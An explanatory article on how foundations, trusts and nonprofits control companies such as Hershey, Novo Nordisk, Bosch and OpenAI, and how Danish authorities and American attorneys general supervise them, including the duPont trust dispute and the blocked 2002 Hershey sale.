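# Regulatory supervision of foundation-controlled companies, from Hershey to OpenAI

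## What is a foundation-controlled company, and why does anyone supervise the foundation?

A foundation-controlled company is one in which a foundation, charitable trust or nonprofit holds enough votes or appointment rights to choose the board. Hershey, which makes chocolate, and Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and weight-loss drugs, are both publicly traded, and outside investors hold most of their shares. The controlling shareholder of each, however, has a purpose and a board but no owner.

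In 1876 the Danish brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation, to which he later left his brewery. Denmark has since adopted foundation ownership more widely than any other country. Foundations own about 1,300 Danish companies, and foundation-controlled companies accounted for 24% of the country's value added and 26% of its exports in 2022, according to Læssø and Hyllegaard in *Den danske fondsmodel* ("The Danish foundation model"). The Carlsberg Foundation published that work in August 2026 for its 150th anniversary and acknowledges in the preface that it is not a neutral observer. Its chair, Majken Schultz, makes the usual argument for the model there, that foundation ownership protects a company from takeover and so lets it put long-term growth ahead of short-term earnings.

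Such companies play a smaller part in other economies, but some are very large, including the German engineering group Bosch and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The original nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, controls it.

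### A body without owners

The Danish parliament wrote a clear definition of a foundation into statute in 2014. *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (Ørberg, Lilja and Friis Hansen, 2024) lists its elements. A foundation is a legal person with its own assets, which the founder has permanently given up and which serve one or more stated purposes. A board independent of the founder governs the foundation, and nobody outside it holds property rights in it. A charter sets out its purpose and rules. A foundation that runs or controls a business is a commercial foundation (many English texts say "enterprise foundation") and comes under a separate act with stricter rules on governance and reporting.

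A charitable trust achieves much the same result through a different legal form. It is property that trustees hold for a public purpose and may not use for themselves. American law relies heavily on trusts, but Danish law does not recognise them. The trust that controls Hershey exists to support the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania, and its trustee is Hershey Trust Company. The OpenAI Foundation is instead an American nonprofit corporation, which has directors but no shareholders who could claim its profits.

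A foundation's lack of an owner matters most when something goes wrong. If the directors of an ordinary company overpay themselves or neglect the business, shareholders can vote them out, take them to court, or sell to a bidder who will replace them. These remedies are often slow and sometimes fail, but shareholders have a financial reason to try them. A foundation's board has no shareholders to answer to. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls Novo Nordisk, employees of the group elect three of the ten board members and the existing board elects the other seven, according to the foundation's *FAQ*. Rasmus Feldthusen, a law professor in Copenhagen interviewed by Læssø and Hyllegaard, calls the commercial foundation in a way the best and the worst of all worlds. It can pursue long-term goals free of short-term interests, but it has no controlling owner who can step in.

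The people a charity serves usually cannot police it themselves. Many charitable purposes, such as medical research, benefit a public so broad that no single member has much reason to sue, and the law tends to bar such suits anyway. In Denmark, beneficiaries by default lack standing, the right to bring a dispute before a court, as Ørberg and colleagues note. Hershey's trust does have a single named beneficiary, the school, but the school would have to sue its own chair. Maria Kraus chairs the school, the chocolate company and the trustee, Hershey Trust Company, which the trust itself owns, according to the proxy statement that Hershey sent its shareholders before their May 2026 meeting.

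The government therefore acts as the missing enforcer. In the United States, this is mainly the job of the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, who enforces charitable purposes on the public's behalf. In Denmark, it is the job of an administrative body called a foundation authority. For commercial foundations, this is the Danish Business Authority, which also keeps the company register. Both countries supervise foundations because of their legal form, so the same reason would apply equally to a foundation that owned only bonds.

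### Capital, votes and the right to appoint

A foundation's "ownership" of a company can refer to its share of the capital, its share of the votes, or a right to appoint directors, which often don't go together. The share of capital is the fraction of the company's equity that the foundation holds, and it normally determines how much the foundation receives of the dividends and of any sale price. The share of votes determines how much weight the foundation has when shareholders elect directors or approve a merger. A company's founding documents can also give one shareholder the right to appoint directors, whatever its share of the capital.

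A foundation can hold most of a company's votes without owning most of its capital if the company issues two classes of shares with different voting rights. In a company with 1,000 shares, for example, a foundation might hold 250 shares with ten votes each, while investors hold the other 750 with one vote each. The foundation owns a quarter of the capital, so it receives $250 of a $1,000 dividend, but it has 2,500 of the 3,250 votes, or about 77%.

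More generally, if the foundation's shares make up a fraction *c* of the capital and each carries *k* votes against one for every other share, its share of the votes is *kc* / (*kc* + 1 − *c*). With ten votes a share, the foundation keeps a majority as long as *c* is above one eleventh. In the example, it could sell 159 of its shares and keep 91. If the sold shares dropped to one vote each, the foundation would have 910 votes to the investors' 909, enough to win every ordinary vote. It would then bear about 9% of any loss in the company's value while still choosing the board.

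Novo Nordisk closely resembles this example. It reported having 1,074,872,000 A shares and 3,390,128,000 B shares at the end of 2025. Each A share carries ten times the votes of a B share. The foundation's wholly owned holding company, Novo Holdings, owns all the A shares, which make up 24% of the capital and 76% of the votes. It also owns some B shares, which bring its totals to 28.1% of the capital and 77.3% of the votes, according to its *Fact Sheet*.

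Hershey uses the same ten-to-one ratio. In March 2026 the trust had 28.0% of all shares, and it and its trustee together had 79.0% of the votes in the main ballot. Under Hershey's certificate of incorporation, the company needs the trustee's approval before it issues shares that would take that majority away. But if the trust's holding drops below 15% of all shares, its ten-vote shares turn into ordinary ones.

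The trustee's 79% of the votes does not let it fill every seat on Hershey's board, because ordinary shareholders elect two of the eleven directors in a separate ballot where the trustee casts only 1.42% of the votes. The trustee also has influence beyond its votes. Three of its own directors sit on Hershey's board, and since February 2026 the board has needed the trustee's agreement to elect its chair.

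The OpenAI foundation's control of the company relies entirely on appointment rights. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft held roughly 27%, but the foundation alone can appoint directors and replace them at any time, through a special class of shares that only it holds (OpenAI, *Our structure*). The 26% excludes a warrant, also described in *Our structure*, that would give the foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The foundation valued its equity at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A stock market listing may provide a newer percentage. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing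 in June 2026 but had not settled the timing, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable company, owns about 94% of Bosch's capital and collects dividends on it, but it has transferred all its votes to a separate body, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* presents this as a way to keep philanthropy separate from the business.

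| Company | Who holds the capital | Who holds the votes or appointment rights | Who supervises the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | Milton Hershey School Trust, 28.0% | Hershey Trust Company, mainly as trustee, 79.0% of votes in the main ballot | Pennsylvania's attorney general |
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation, through Novo Holdings, 28.1% | Novo Nordisk Foundation, through Novo Holdings, 77.3% of votes | Danish Business Authority |
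| Bosch | Robert Bosch Stiftung, about 94% | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, most of the votes | No foundation authority, since neither body is a foundation in law |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, 26% in October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes all directors | Attorneys general of Delaware and California |

The supervisors also differ. The Danish Business Authority routinely oversees commercial foundations through registration, annual reports and sample checks. An American attorney general is responsible for a whole state's legal business and takes up a charity's control of a company when a case arises. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both dealt with OpenAI because the nonprofit is chartered in Delaware and has its headquarters in San Francisco. A spokesman for Delaware's attorney general said that such intervention "does not happen often" and usually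 concerns nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*.

### What a supervisor may ask

Legality review is one of two ways to supervise a foundation's board. The supervisor checks only whether the board has followed the law and the foundation's charter. If the charter reserves all grants for medical research and the board pays for a football stadium, the supervisor can object even if the stadium is popular.

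In merits review, a supervisor judges whether a lawful decision was a good one. Suppose the charter lets the board sell some of its shares, and the board sells them at the market price to build a reserve. A supervisor with this wider power could object that the board should have waited a year for a better price, while one limited to legality review would have to let the sale stand.

In practice the line is less clear than the definitions suggest, because the law itself requires some care, and a bad enough decision can be unlawful. Danish board members who act negligently can owe damages, and Ørberg and colleagues add that board members may act only in the foundation's interest. The authority must also approve in advance any decision that might endanger the foundation's existence, and it is hard to judge that danger without considering whether the plan is sound. Still, the same guide describes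 boards as having a good deal of discretion, and a supervisor cannot act merely because it disagrees with a board.

An operating decision is a choice about how the company runs its business, such as whether Hershey closes a plant or how long OpenAI tests a new model before release. The managers and board of the operating company, the business that makes and sells the products, make these decisions. Food inspectors, drug agencies and securities regulators deal with the operating company directly, whoever owns it, but a foundation authority does not.

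The Danish Business Authority is several steps removed from Novo Nordisk's business decisions. It supervises the foundation's board. A committee of that board selects the directors of Novo Holdings, which nominates two members of Novo Nordisk's board and casts 77.3% of the votes when shareholders elect the rest. Novo Nordisk's board appoints the executives, who decide what to make and where. Each body uses its own judgement, and the authority has formal power only over the foundation's board.

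A foundation's supervisor can hardly ignore how the board uses its control of the company, since that control is often the most valuable thing the foundation has. On a narrower view, supervision stops at the foundation, because the company is a separate legal person and a board that has chosen competent directors has done its duty. Danish law gives the wider view some support. According to the official remarks that accompany the act on commercial foundations, a foundation is expected to be an active owner of the companies it controls. A board that never used its votes might therefore fall short of its legal duties, though the remarks do not specify what an active owner should want from the company.

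Whether an operating decision can breach the foundation's purpose also depends on what that purpose is. Hershey's trust exists for a school, which it funds with income from the chocolate company. The Robert Bosch Stiftung likewise spends its dividends on charitable work unrelated to car parts. In both cases a poor operating decision costs the charity money without breaching its purpose. The OpenAI Foundation has the same stated mission as the company it controls, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If the company released a dangerous model after too little testing, that operating decision could also be a failure by the charity to pursue the purpose that the attorneys general are responsible for enforcing.

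## What can an American attorney general do about a charity that controls a company?

An attorney general can demand a charity's records, object to its accounts, and ask a judge to block its plans, order its trustees to repay money, or replace them. The judge makes the final decision on nearly all of this. The threat of a lawsuit often leads to an agreement before a judge rules, and the agreement can include terms that a court might never have ordered.

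An attorney general's powers, like the Danish authority's, apply only to the charity. The attorney general can challenge how trustees use their votes in a company but cannot give orders to the company's managers.

### Where the power comes from

In English law the king was the guardian of all charities, and his attorney general brought cases on their behalf in the Court of Chancery. American states kept this arrangement, with the state replacing the king as guardian. Lawyers still call the guardian's role *parens patriae*, "parent of the country".

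In a 1979 case about the charitable trust of the industrialist Alfred I. duPont, a Florida court gave the usual justification for having a single official decide which cases to bring, which is that trustees would face endless litigation if any member of the public could sue. Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal repeated that reasoning in *Jennings v. Durden* (2024), a later dispute over the same trust.

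State legislatures have since added statutes, which vary considerably. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General says its charity section reviews trustees' conduct, oversees nonprofit mergers and can seek to revoke the articles of a nonprofit that abuses its powers. Pennsylvania's section 7203 covers charitable trusts with voting control of certain publicly traded companies, a description that fits Hershey's trust. *Attorney General Offices and Notices* lists section 7203 among the statutes that require notice to the attorney general or the office's consent.

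California relies more on routine reporting. Most charities that operate or raise money there must register with the attorney general and file annual reports, and a charity must give notice before it disposes of substantially all its assets. Delaware keeps no comparable register. Its attorney general may act for the public when the public is a trust's beneficiary, as the Delaware Department of Justice explained in *Delaware's Motion to Intervene in DuPont Trust Case Granted by Florida Court*.

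### The tools and what a court must find

An attorney general can ask a charity for documents without a court's permission. If the charity refuses a subpoena, a judge will generally enforce it as long as the inquiry is within the office's authority, the request is reasonably specific and the documents are relevant. The office doesn't have to show wrongdoing. Attorneys general also receive some information without asking for it. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Rule 4.4*, for example, the attorney general must receive at least 20 days' written notice of almost any court proceeding that affects a charitable interest.

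An attorney general can **object to the trustees' accounts**. Trustees periodically ask a court to confirm an account of what they have received, spent and kept, and confirmation generally protects them from later claims about anything the account disclosed. If the attorney general objects, the court decides whether the trustees breached a duty in the transactions at issue. The attorney general can use the threat of an objection to bargain with the trustees. In 2013 Pennsylvania's attorney general, Kathleen Kane, filed a notice of no objection to the Hershey trustees' account after they had agreed to a set of reforms (Nonprofit Issues, *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*). Kane imposed no penalties.

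A preliminary injunction stops a charity from acting while a case continues. In Pennsylvania, the attorney general must persuade the judge that the charity's plan would do immediate harm that money could not repair, that the state is likely to win, and that refusing the order would do more harm than granting it. The order must also preserve the status quo, go no further than necessary, and not harm the public interest. *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002) concerned such an order, which a judge issued in 2002 to bar Hershey's trust from committing itself to a sale of the company.

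A court can order trustees to repay a charity personally, a remedy called a surcharge, if it finds that they breached a duty and that the breach caused a loss or brought them an improper gain. Trustees do not have to repay losses just because an investment they chose carefully later did badly. The clearest cases therefore involve people who took the money. In October 2024, a Pennsylvania court ordered a pastor to pay $305,704 over allegations that ministry funds were spent on rent, vehicles and other personal expenses, according to Regulatory Oversight's *State AGs Crack Down on Charity Fraud* (2024).

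Under Pennsylvania's trust statute, a court can remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust, for unfitness or persistent failure to administer the trust effectively, for a breakdown between co-trustees that substantially impairs the trust's administration, or after a substantial change of circumstances. The court must also find that removal best serves the beneficiaries and is consistent with the trust's main purposes, and that a suitable replacement is available. In California, a court can remove a director of a nonprofit corporation for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties, and the attorney general may bring the case. Neither test would ordinarily allow a court to remove a trustee or director for a defensible decision that the attorney general disliked.

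A court can redirect charitable property to a new purpose under the doctrine of *cy pres* (Norman French for "as near as possible"). In Pennsylvania and Delaware, the court must find that the original purpose has become unlawful, impracticable or wasteful, or, in Delaware only, impossible. The new use should stay close to what the donor intended. California's courts have traditionally also looked for a general charitable intention behind the specific gift. The attorney general can ask for the change, support it or oppose it.

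*Cy pres* often comes up when a charity has more money than its founder planned for. In 2020 a judge approved the Milton Hershey School's $350 million plan to build six free early childhood centres. Critics had argued that the plan would abandon the founders' aim of running a home for children in need. Courts can also use *cy pres* to redirect money when a charity has failed its donors. Nineteen states and the Federal Trade Commission took action against Kars-R-Us, which had raised more than $45 million from vehicle donations for breast cancer screening. Only about $126,815, or 0.28%, paid for screenings. The defendants paid $550,000, which the court sent to another screening charity, according to the National Association of State Charity Officials' *Annual Report on State Enforcement and Regulation* (2026).

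An attorney general can also use these tools before a transaction goes ahead. Under its *Review Protocol for Fundamental Change Transactions Affecting Health Care Nonprofits*, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General asks for financial and corporate records when a health care nonprofit plans a sale or merger that needs court approval, and then decides whether to object. A charity that wants to close a deal has good reason to settle before the hearing. The attorneys general of California and Delaware similarly obtained agreements from OpenAI in 2025 instead of suing to stop its restructuring.

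### Who else may sue

The leading Pennsylvania ruling on private suits concerns the Milton Hershey School's own graduates.

Around 1990, the school's alumni association came to believe that the trust was diverting resources from its purpose of helping orphaned children. It took its concerns to the attorney general and helped pay for the investigation that followed. The attorney general concluded that the trustee was not acting in line with the trust's purpose, and in 2002 the attorney general's office, the school and Hershey Trust Company signed an agreement on how to run the trust and school. A year later they changed the agreement so heavily that they essentially cancelled it, and the association went to court to have the 2002 version restored.

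The trial court found that the association had no standing. The Commonwealth Court, an intermediate court, reversed that decision by four votes to three, holding that the association had a "special interest" in the trust, a long-recognised exception. To decide this, the court considered how extraordinary the alleged acts and the requested remedy were, whether there was misconduct, whether the attorney general was available and effective, how the people concerned were related to the charity, and any other circumstances. The majority pointed to the association's 70 years of involvement with the school, and to the falling number of children served by a trust with more than $5 billion.

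In December 2006 the state's highest court reversed again (*In re Milton Hershey School*, reproduced on FindLaw). Anyone who sues must have a substantial, direct and immediate interest in the outcome, and the judges found that the association had no such interest because it stood to gain or lose nothing itself. The deed of trust didn't mention the association and ended a child's benefits at graduation. In an earlier case a court had let a Catholic diocese sue a foundation's trustees, but that trust gave the bishop a role in choosing scholarship recipients. The judges called the alumni's concern real and commendable, but said the trust did not provide for a "shadow board" of graduates.

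The attorney general had appealed on the same side as the trust and the school. The attorneys general of Massachusetts, Maine, New Hampshire, North Dakota and other states supported that appeal, according to the list of lawyers in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *In re Milton Hershey School* (2006). The argument for their position is that a private group with its own aims could otherwise reopen every settlement. But the association was complaining partly that the attorney general had given up an agreement produced by the office's own investigation, and the court held that disagreeing with that decision gave the association no right to sue. This leaves a serious gap, because if a Pennsylvania attorney general accepts weak terms in a settlement, outsiders can complain and lobby but can rarely get a judge to review those terms.

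A few others can still sue. Trustees can sue their co-trustees, and in Pennsylvania, members of a charitable organisation and people with a special interest can sue too. California's nonprofit statute allows suits by directors, officers, people with a contractual or property interest in the charity's assets, and anyone the attorney general authorises to sue in the state's interest. Ordinary customers and employees of a charity-controlled company would not normally qualify.

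### The federal limit on business holdings

Federal tax law discourages many foundations from controlling a company at all. Congress added the rule, section 4943 of the tax code, in 1969, amid concern that wealthy families were using tax-exempt foundations to keep control of their businesses. The Internal Revenue Service enforces it, not the attorneys general.

The section applies to private foundations, which typically get their money from one person, family or company. A private foundation and its insiders (major donors, their relatives, the foundation's managers and some related entities) may together hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people have effective control of the company.

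Suppose a founder leaves a foundation 60% of a company worth $1 billion, which has a single class of shares, and the founder's children own another 5%. The children's shares count towards the 20% allowance, so the foundation may keep 15%. The other 45%, worth $450 million, is excess. The foundation normally has five years to dispose of shares it receives as a gift or bequest, and the tax authorities can grant five more for a large or complicated holding. If it misses the deadline, it owes 10% of the value of the excess for each year, here $45 million. If it still hasn't sold after a further period, it owes an additional tax of 200%, or $900 million, which few foundations would risk. An American private foundation could not keep anything like the Novo Nordisk Foundation's 77.3% of the votes, which helps explain why the Danish model is rare in the United States.

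In 2018 Congress created an exception modelled on Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to a foundation and whose deadline for a sale was approaching. To qualify:

- The foundation must own all of the company's voting stock and must not have bought it.
- The company must pay all its net operating income to the foundation within 120 days of the end of each tax year, though it may hold back reasonable reserves.
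- Major donors and their families cannot be directors, officers, employees or contractors of the company, and cannot have loans from it.
- Most of the foundation's board must be neither directors or officers of the company nor relatives of a major donor.

Hershey's trust and the OpenAI Foundation would fail the first condition, since each owns less than a third of its company. Neither has needed the exception, because the limit generally doesn't apply to public charities. Tax law treats schools and many trusts that support them as public charities, so Hershey's trust can keep its controlling stake. OpenAI's nonprofit has also filed its tax returns as a public charity.

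OpenAI's position may be less secure than Hershey's. A charity that qualifies as a public charity because of broad public donations must keep passing a test of where its money comes from, and large dividends from a company count against it. If the OpenAI Foundation became a private foundation, its power to appoint every director would put it far over a limit measured in votes for directors.

### Delaware's suit over the duPont trust

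The longest recent test of these powers ended in October 2026. Alfred duPont died in Florida in 1935 and left most of his fortune to a charitable trust. The trust funds the Nemours Foundation, which runs children's hospitals and clinics in several states. DuPont's will gave "first consideration" to residents of Delaware, his native state, and that phrase has led to nearly half a century of litigation.

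Delaware's first suit, in the late 1970s, came close to the question of corporate control. The trust's businesses included banking, timber and paper, and it also acquired a railway. Delaware accused the trustees of mismanagement, conflicts of interest and holding unproductive assets, namely their shares in the St. Joe Paper Company and Florida National Bank. It asked for an injunction, repayment and the removal of some trustees.

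The settlement of January 1980 was mostly about money and services. Each year the trustees had to pay Nemours the greater of the trust's net income and 3% of its market value, and no more than half of the distributions could be spent outside Delaware. The 3% rule addressed a common complaint about foundations with controlling stakes, that their shares can be worth a great deal but pay very little. By 2009 the trust was worth $4.6 billion, so the rule would have required at least $138 million a year, however small the dividends. None of the terms that the Delaware Department of Justice lists concerned how the trustees should run the companies.

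Delaware sued again in 2017 over the 50% cap on spending outside the state. Judge Scott Makar later explained that a trust distributing $100 million could spend all of it in Delaware but could not spend $75 million of it in Florida, Jacksonville Today reported. Delaware alleged that the trustees had kept to the cap for decades and then changed their accounting, by labelling spending in Maryland, New Jersey and Pennsylvania as "Delaware Operations" and charging administrative costs from all five states to Delaware's share. The complaint claimed that no trust money had paid for health care in Delaware in 2016. The trustees rejected this and pointed to the growth of the trust and of Nemours' facilities in the state.

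The parties argued for much of the next eight years over whether Delaware could sue. Florida's attorney general, the trust's ordinary supervisor, joined the case on the trustees' side, although a predecessor had backed Delaware in the 1970s in a brief joined by 29 other states. The trial court ruled against Delaware, but the appeal judges reversed the ruling in May 2024. Delaware had the special interest that Hershey's alumni lacked, because the will named its residents. WUSF's *Florida Supreme Court won't hear case over duPont trust and Nemours Foundation* (2025) reported that the argument ended in February 2025.

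The parties settled shortly before trial, according to Analysis Group (2026), a consulting firm that worked for Delaware's side, so no court decided whether the trustees had broken the 1980 agreement. The settlement commits $950 million over 11 years to the health of Delaware's children, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *A.I. duPont Charitable Trust, Nemours Foundation, and DOJ Launch Historic Agreement* (2026). That averages about $86 million a year. At least $237.5 million is for Nemours' Delaware campus, and a five-member committee will set the rules for grants, according to Goodlede's *Delaware secures $950M settlement from Nemours Foundation over du Pont trust*, a summary of local reporting.

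Delaware won a very large sum by the standards of charity enforcement, and it had unusually good documents to rely on, a will that named the state's residents and a signed agreement that set a percentage. Both claims in the 2017 suit were about where charitable money went, and neither asked a court to judge how anyone ran a business.

### How many people do this work

State charity offices are small. The Urban Institute and Columbia Law School surveyed them for a 2016 study and counted the equivalent of about 355 full-time staff nationwide, with fewer than ten in most offices. The United States has about 1.8 million nonprofit organisations, according to Open Casebook's *Non-Profit Corporations, Charities, and Foundations* (2025), or roughly 5,000 per staff member. This ratio somewhat overstates the workload because not every nonprofit is a charity, but many staff also register fundraisers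 and answer public complaints.

An attorney general's office can hire outside help for a big case. In the 2024 duPont appeal, Delaware's side listed five lawyers from two private firms and one deputy attorney general, and the state's lawyers also retained Analysis Group to review the financial records. Those experts were checking spending against a fixed percentage. An attorney general challenging a controlled company's decision about product safety would need a different kind of expert and would have no percentage to measure the decision against.

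## How did Pennsylvania stop the sale of Hershey in 2002, and what did it cost?

In September 2002 a Pennsylvania judge temporarily barred Hershey's trustees from agreeing to sell the chocolate company. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had requested the order because a buyer might close plants and lay off workers in the town of Hershey. Two weeks after the order, the trustees abandoned the sale, even though they had a $12.5 billion offer. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates the loss to the company's shareholders at $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. The paper's own data suggest losses closer to $2.2 billion and $700 million.

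### A school, a company and a town

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine had no children. In 1909 they signed a deed of trust for a boarding school in Derry Township, which includes the town of Hershey. The deed reserved places for poor, healthy white boys whose fathers had died. Boys from three nearby counties had first claim, followed by those from the rest of Pennsylvania and then the rest of the country. (The trust dropped the racial restriction in 1970 and the restriction to boys in 1976.) The deed also required that the trust's income be "exclusively devoted" to the school. In 1918, after Catherine's death, Hershey gave the trust most of his fortune, including his shares in the chocolate company, then worth $60 million.

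The deed did not require the trustees to keep those shares, and it gave them "full power and authority" to invest in securities they considered safe. But Hershey left the shares in the trust until he died in 1945, and he built a town around his factory, with houses, banks, a hospital, a hotel and a theatre. He also set up separate charities for the township's residents and its public schools. In 2002 both sides could say they were carrying out his wishes, since the trustees relied on the deed he had signed and their opponents relied on what he had done during his life.

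### Why the trustees wanted to sell

By July 2002 the trust was worth $5.8 billion, and Hershey shares made up 57% of that. Such a concentrated holding adds risk without adding expected return. An equal holding in ten unrelated companies with the same expected return and the same risk has one tenth the variance of a holding in just one of them. The trustees' investment adviser later testified that their portfolio was twice as risky as that of a typical college or independent school.

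The attorney general's own office had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify at meetings in December 2001, while it was investigating alumni complaints about them. The evidence for those meetings is mainly Wall Street Journal reporting, whose unnamed sources also said the office had not advocated selling the company. Klick and Sitkoff record that the office later conceded in court papers that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified, which fits the Journal's account.

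In March 2002 the trustees voted 15 to 2 to explore a sale. They asked Hershey Foods, as the company was then called, to seek bids for the whole business rather than buy back some of the trust's shares. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 25 July. Hershey Trust Company confirmed it in a press release the same day, citing its "fiduciary responsibilities to diversify and protect the assets of the trust" (quoted in Education Week, 2002).

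### From the announcement to the withdrawal

Hershey's chief executive, Richard Lenny, had tears in his eyes when he told employees about the planned sale, and he said publicly that he disagreed with the trustees. Six former trustees opposed the sale, and residents organised a campaign called "Derail the Sale". Fisher, the Republican candidate for governor that autumn, also opposed it, as did his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell. On 6 August Fisher met several trustees and proposed other ways to diversify. They considered his ideas for a day and decided to continue with the sale.

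On 12 August Fisher petitioned the Orphans' Court of Dauphin County, the local court that oversees trusts, to make any sale conditional on its approval. Eleven days later he asked for a preliminary injunction. His main witness at the hearing on 3 September, former Hershey chief executive Richard Zimmerman, expected a buyer to cut duplicated jobs and then shut the less efficient plants, probably starting with the nearly hundred-year-old factory in Hershey. Judge Warren Morgan granted the injunction the next day. Bidders could keep preparing their offers, but the trustees could not enter any agreement or understanding that might commit them to a sale.

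Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, offered $12.5 billion in cash and shares, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion, or about $75 a share. The trustees met on 17 September at a hotel in Valley Forge and argued for ten hours. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at home. Just before midnight they voted ten to seven to reject every bid.

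The Commonwealth Court upheld the injunction the following day, four to one. Legal experts quoted in the press had expected the trustees to win that appeal, so the injunction alone can't explain why they withdrew. The trustees also faced an angry town, two hostile candidates for governor and an attorney general who, in their view, had pressed them to diversify and then attacked them for trying.

In October Morgan lifted the injunction because it no longer served a purpose. He ordered the trustees to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell control, and called them "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve", according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*. In November Fisher announced that ten of the seventeen trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Four new trustees,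 all from central Pennsylvania, replaced them.

### How harm to a town became a reason to restrain a school's trustees

Trustees normally owe their loyalty to the beneficiary alone, so a trustee who turned down a good price to please local residents would ordinarily breach that duty. Fisher's lawyers argued that the ultimate beneficiary was the public, not the school, because every charitable trust exists for the public's benefit. They concluded that trustees could not use a charity's property in a way that injured the public.

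Morgan accepted much of this in a written opinion, which President Judge Colins attached to the appeal ruling. Morgan began with the settled rule that the attorney general must take part in any case affecting a charitable trust because the public is the "real party in interest". He concluded that the attorney general could ask whether trustees were using a power against the public interest, even if the deed gave them that power. He counted Hershey's workers and Derry Township's residents as part of the public, along with the children the school might serve. Morgan held that he could restrain the trustees while he considered the remaining issues, because Zimmerman's evidence showed that job losses were likely and nobody could undo a completed sale.

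Using the attorney general's power over the trust to protect factory workers, as well as the schoolchildren it served, was new. Morgan cited no case in which an attorney general had blocked an otherwise lawful investment decision to protect people outside the trust. He did write that he knew of no case in which a court had applied the trustees' duty of loyalty against an attorney general who was protecting the public.

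Morgan also gave reasons that fit more easily within ordinary trust law. He thought the founder might have wanted the trust to keep control, because Hershey had long held on to the shares and had chosen a small local company as trustee. He also thought the sale might be so unreasonable that it abused the trustees' discretion. Pennsylvania had not required trustees to diversify before 1999, and the law it passed that year exempted existing trusts. The school also did not need money. In 1999 the trustees had told Morgan that they had more than enough to run it forever, and had asked him to let them spend surplus income on a research institute for needy children. He had refused because the institute was outside the founders' intent.

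The trustees replied that a charity benefits the public by achieving its purpose, which here was educating needy children. Jobs at a company whose shares the charity owns are not part of that purpose.

On appeal, Colins and the majority called the attorney general's authority an important question but left it open, deciding only whether Morgan had apparently reasonable grounds for a temporary order. Judge Pellegrini, the lone dissenter, argued that the attorney general could protect only the people whom the founder had meant to help. He read the precedents Morgan relied on the same way. One concerned the children who might live in an orphans' home, and another concerned a new use for a gift too small for its original purpose. He also thought that Fisher had sued too early, because nobody could judge a sale's effects before seeing its terms. Wrigley's promise about the factories gives that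 objection some force. Pellegrini warned that if the majority were right, an attorney general could join in the decisions of every charity in the state.

The Commonwealth Court told Morgan to decide the main case within 30 days, but by then the trustees had withdrawn. No court gave a final ruling on Fisher's theory, so the 2002 litigation is a weak precedent for using charity law to protect a controlled company's workers.

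### What Act 133 requires

The legislature soon strengthened Fisher's legal position. His office had announced in August that it was drafting a bill, and the governor signed it as Act 133 on 6 November 2002, the day after Fisher lost the election. The act amended the state's prudent investor rule, which governs how trustees manage a trust's property.

The act requires trustees of a charitable trust to consider an asset's special relationship with the community and its economic impact there as a principal business. Stricter rules apply to a trust that has voting control of a publicly traded company it received from its founder and has most of its beneficiaries at a principal location in Pennsylvania. Such a trust must notify the attorney general at least 60 days before it completes or votes for a sale or merger that would end its control, according to the text in Justia's *2021 Pennsylvania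 Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2021). It must also notify the company's employees in Pennsylvania.

If the attorney general challenges the sale, the trustees must justify it with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not. They must prove that the sale is necessary either to keep the company economically viable and prevent a significant loss of trust assets, or to avoid impairing the trust's charitable purpose.

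This test is much stricter than legality review, and stricter even than ordinary merits review, because it requires the sale to be necessary, not just a good decision. The 2002 plan would probably have failed it. Hershey was profitable, the school had more income than it spent, and the trustees' only stated reason for selling was to spread their risk. Harvey Dale, in *Prudence Perverted* (2006), described the amendment as ratifying the attorney general's "ill-advised" position.

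### Measuring the cost

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study, a standard method in finance for estimating how far a piece of news moved a share price. They estimated how Hershey's shares normally moved with the market from the 100 trading days before the news broke. The expected return on each later day was then *λ* + *φM*, where *M* is the day's return on the S&P 500, *φ* measures how strongly Hershey's shares follow the index, and *λ* is a constant. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

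On 25 July Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30, or 25.3%. The expected return that day was −0.2%, so the abnormal return was 25.5%. Over the previous 100 days, abnormal returns had a standard deviation of about 1.2%, so the jump was 21 standard deviations.

| Date in 2002 | News | Closing price | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Plan to sell becomes public | $78.30 | +25.5% |
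| 4 September | Morgan issues the injunction | $72.51 | −4.7% |
| 18 September | First trading day after the trustees withdraw | $65.00 | −11.8% |

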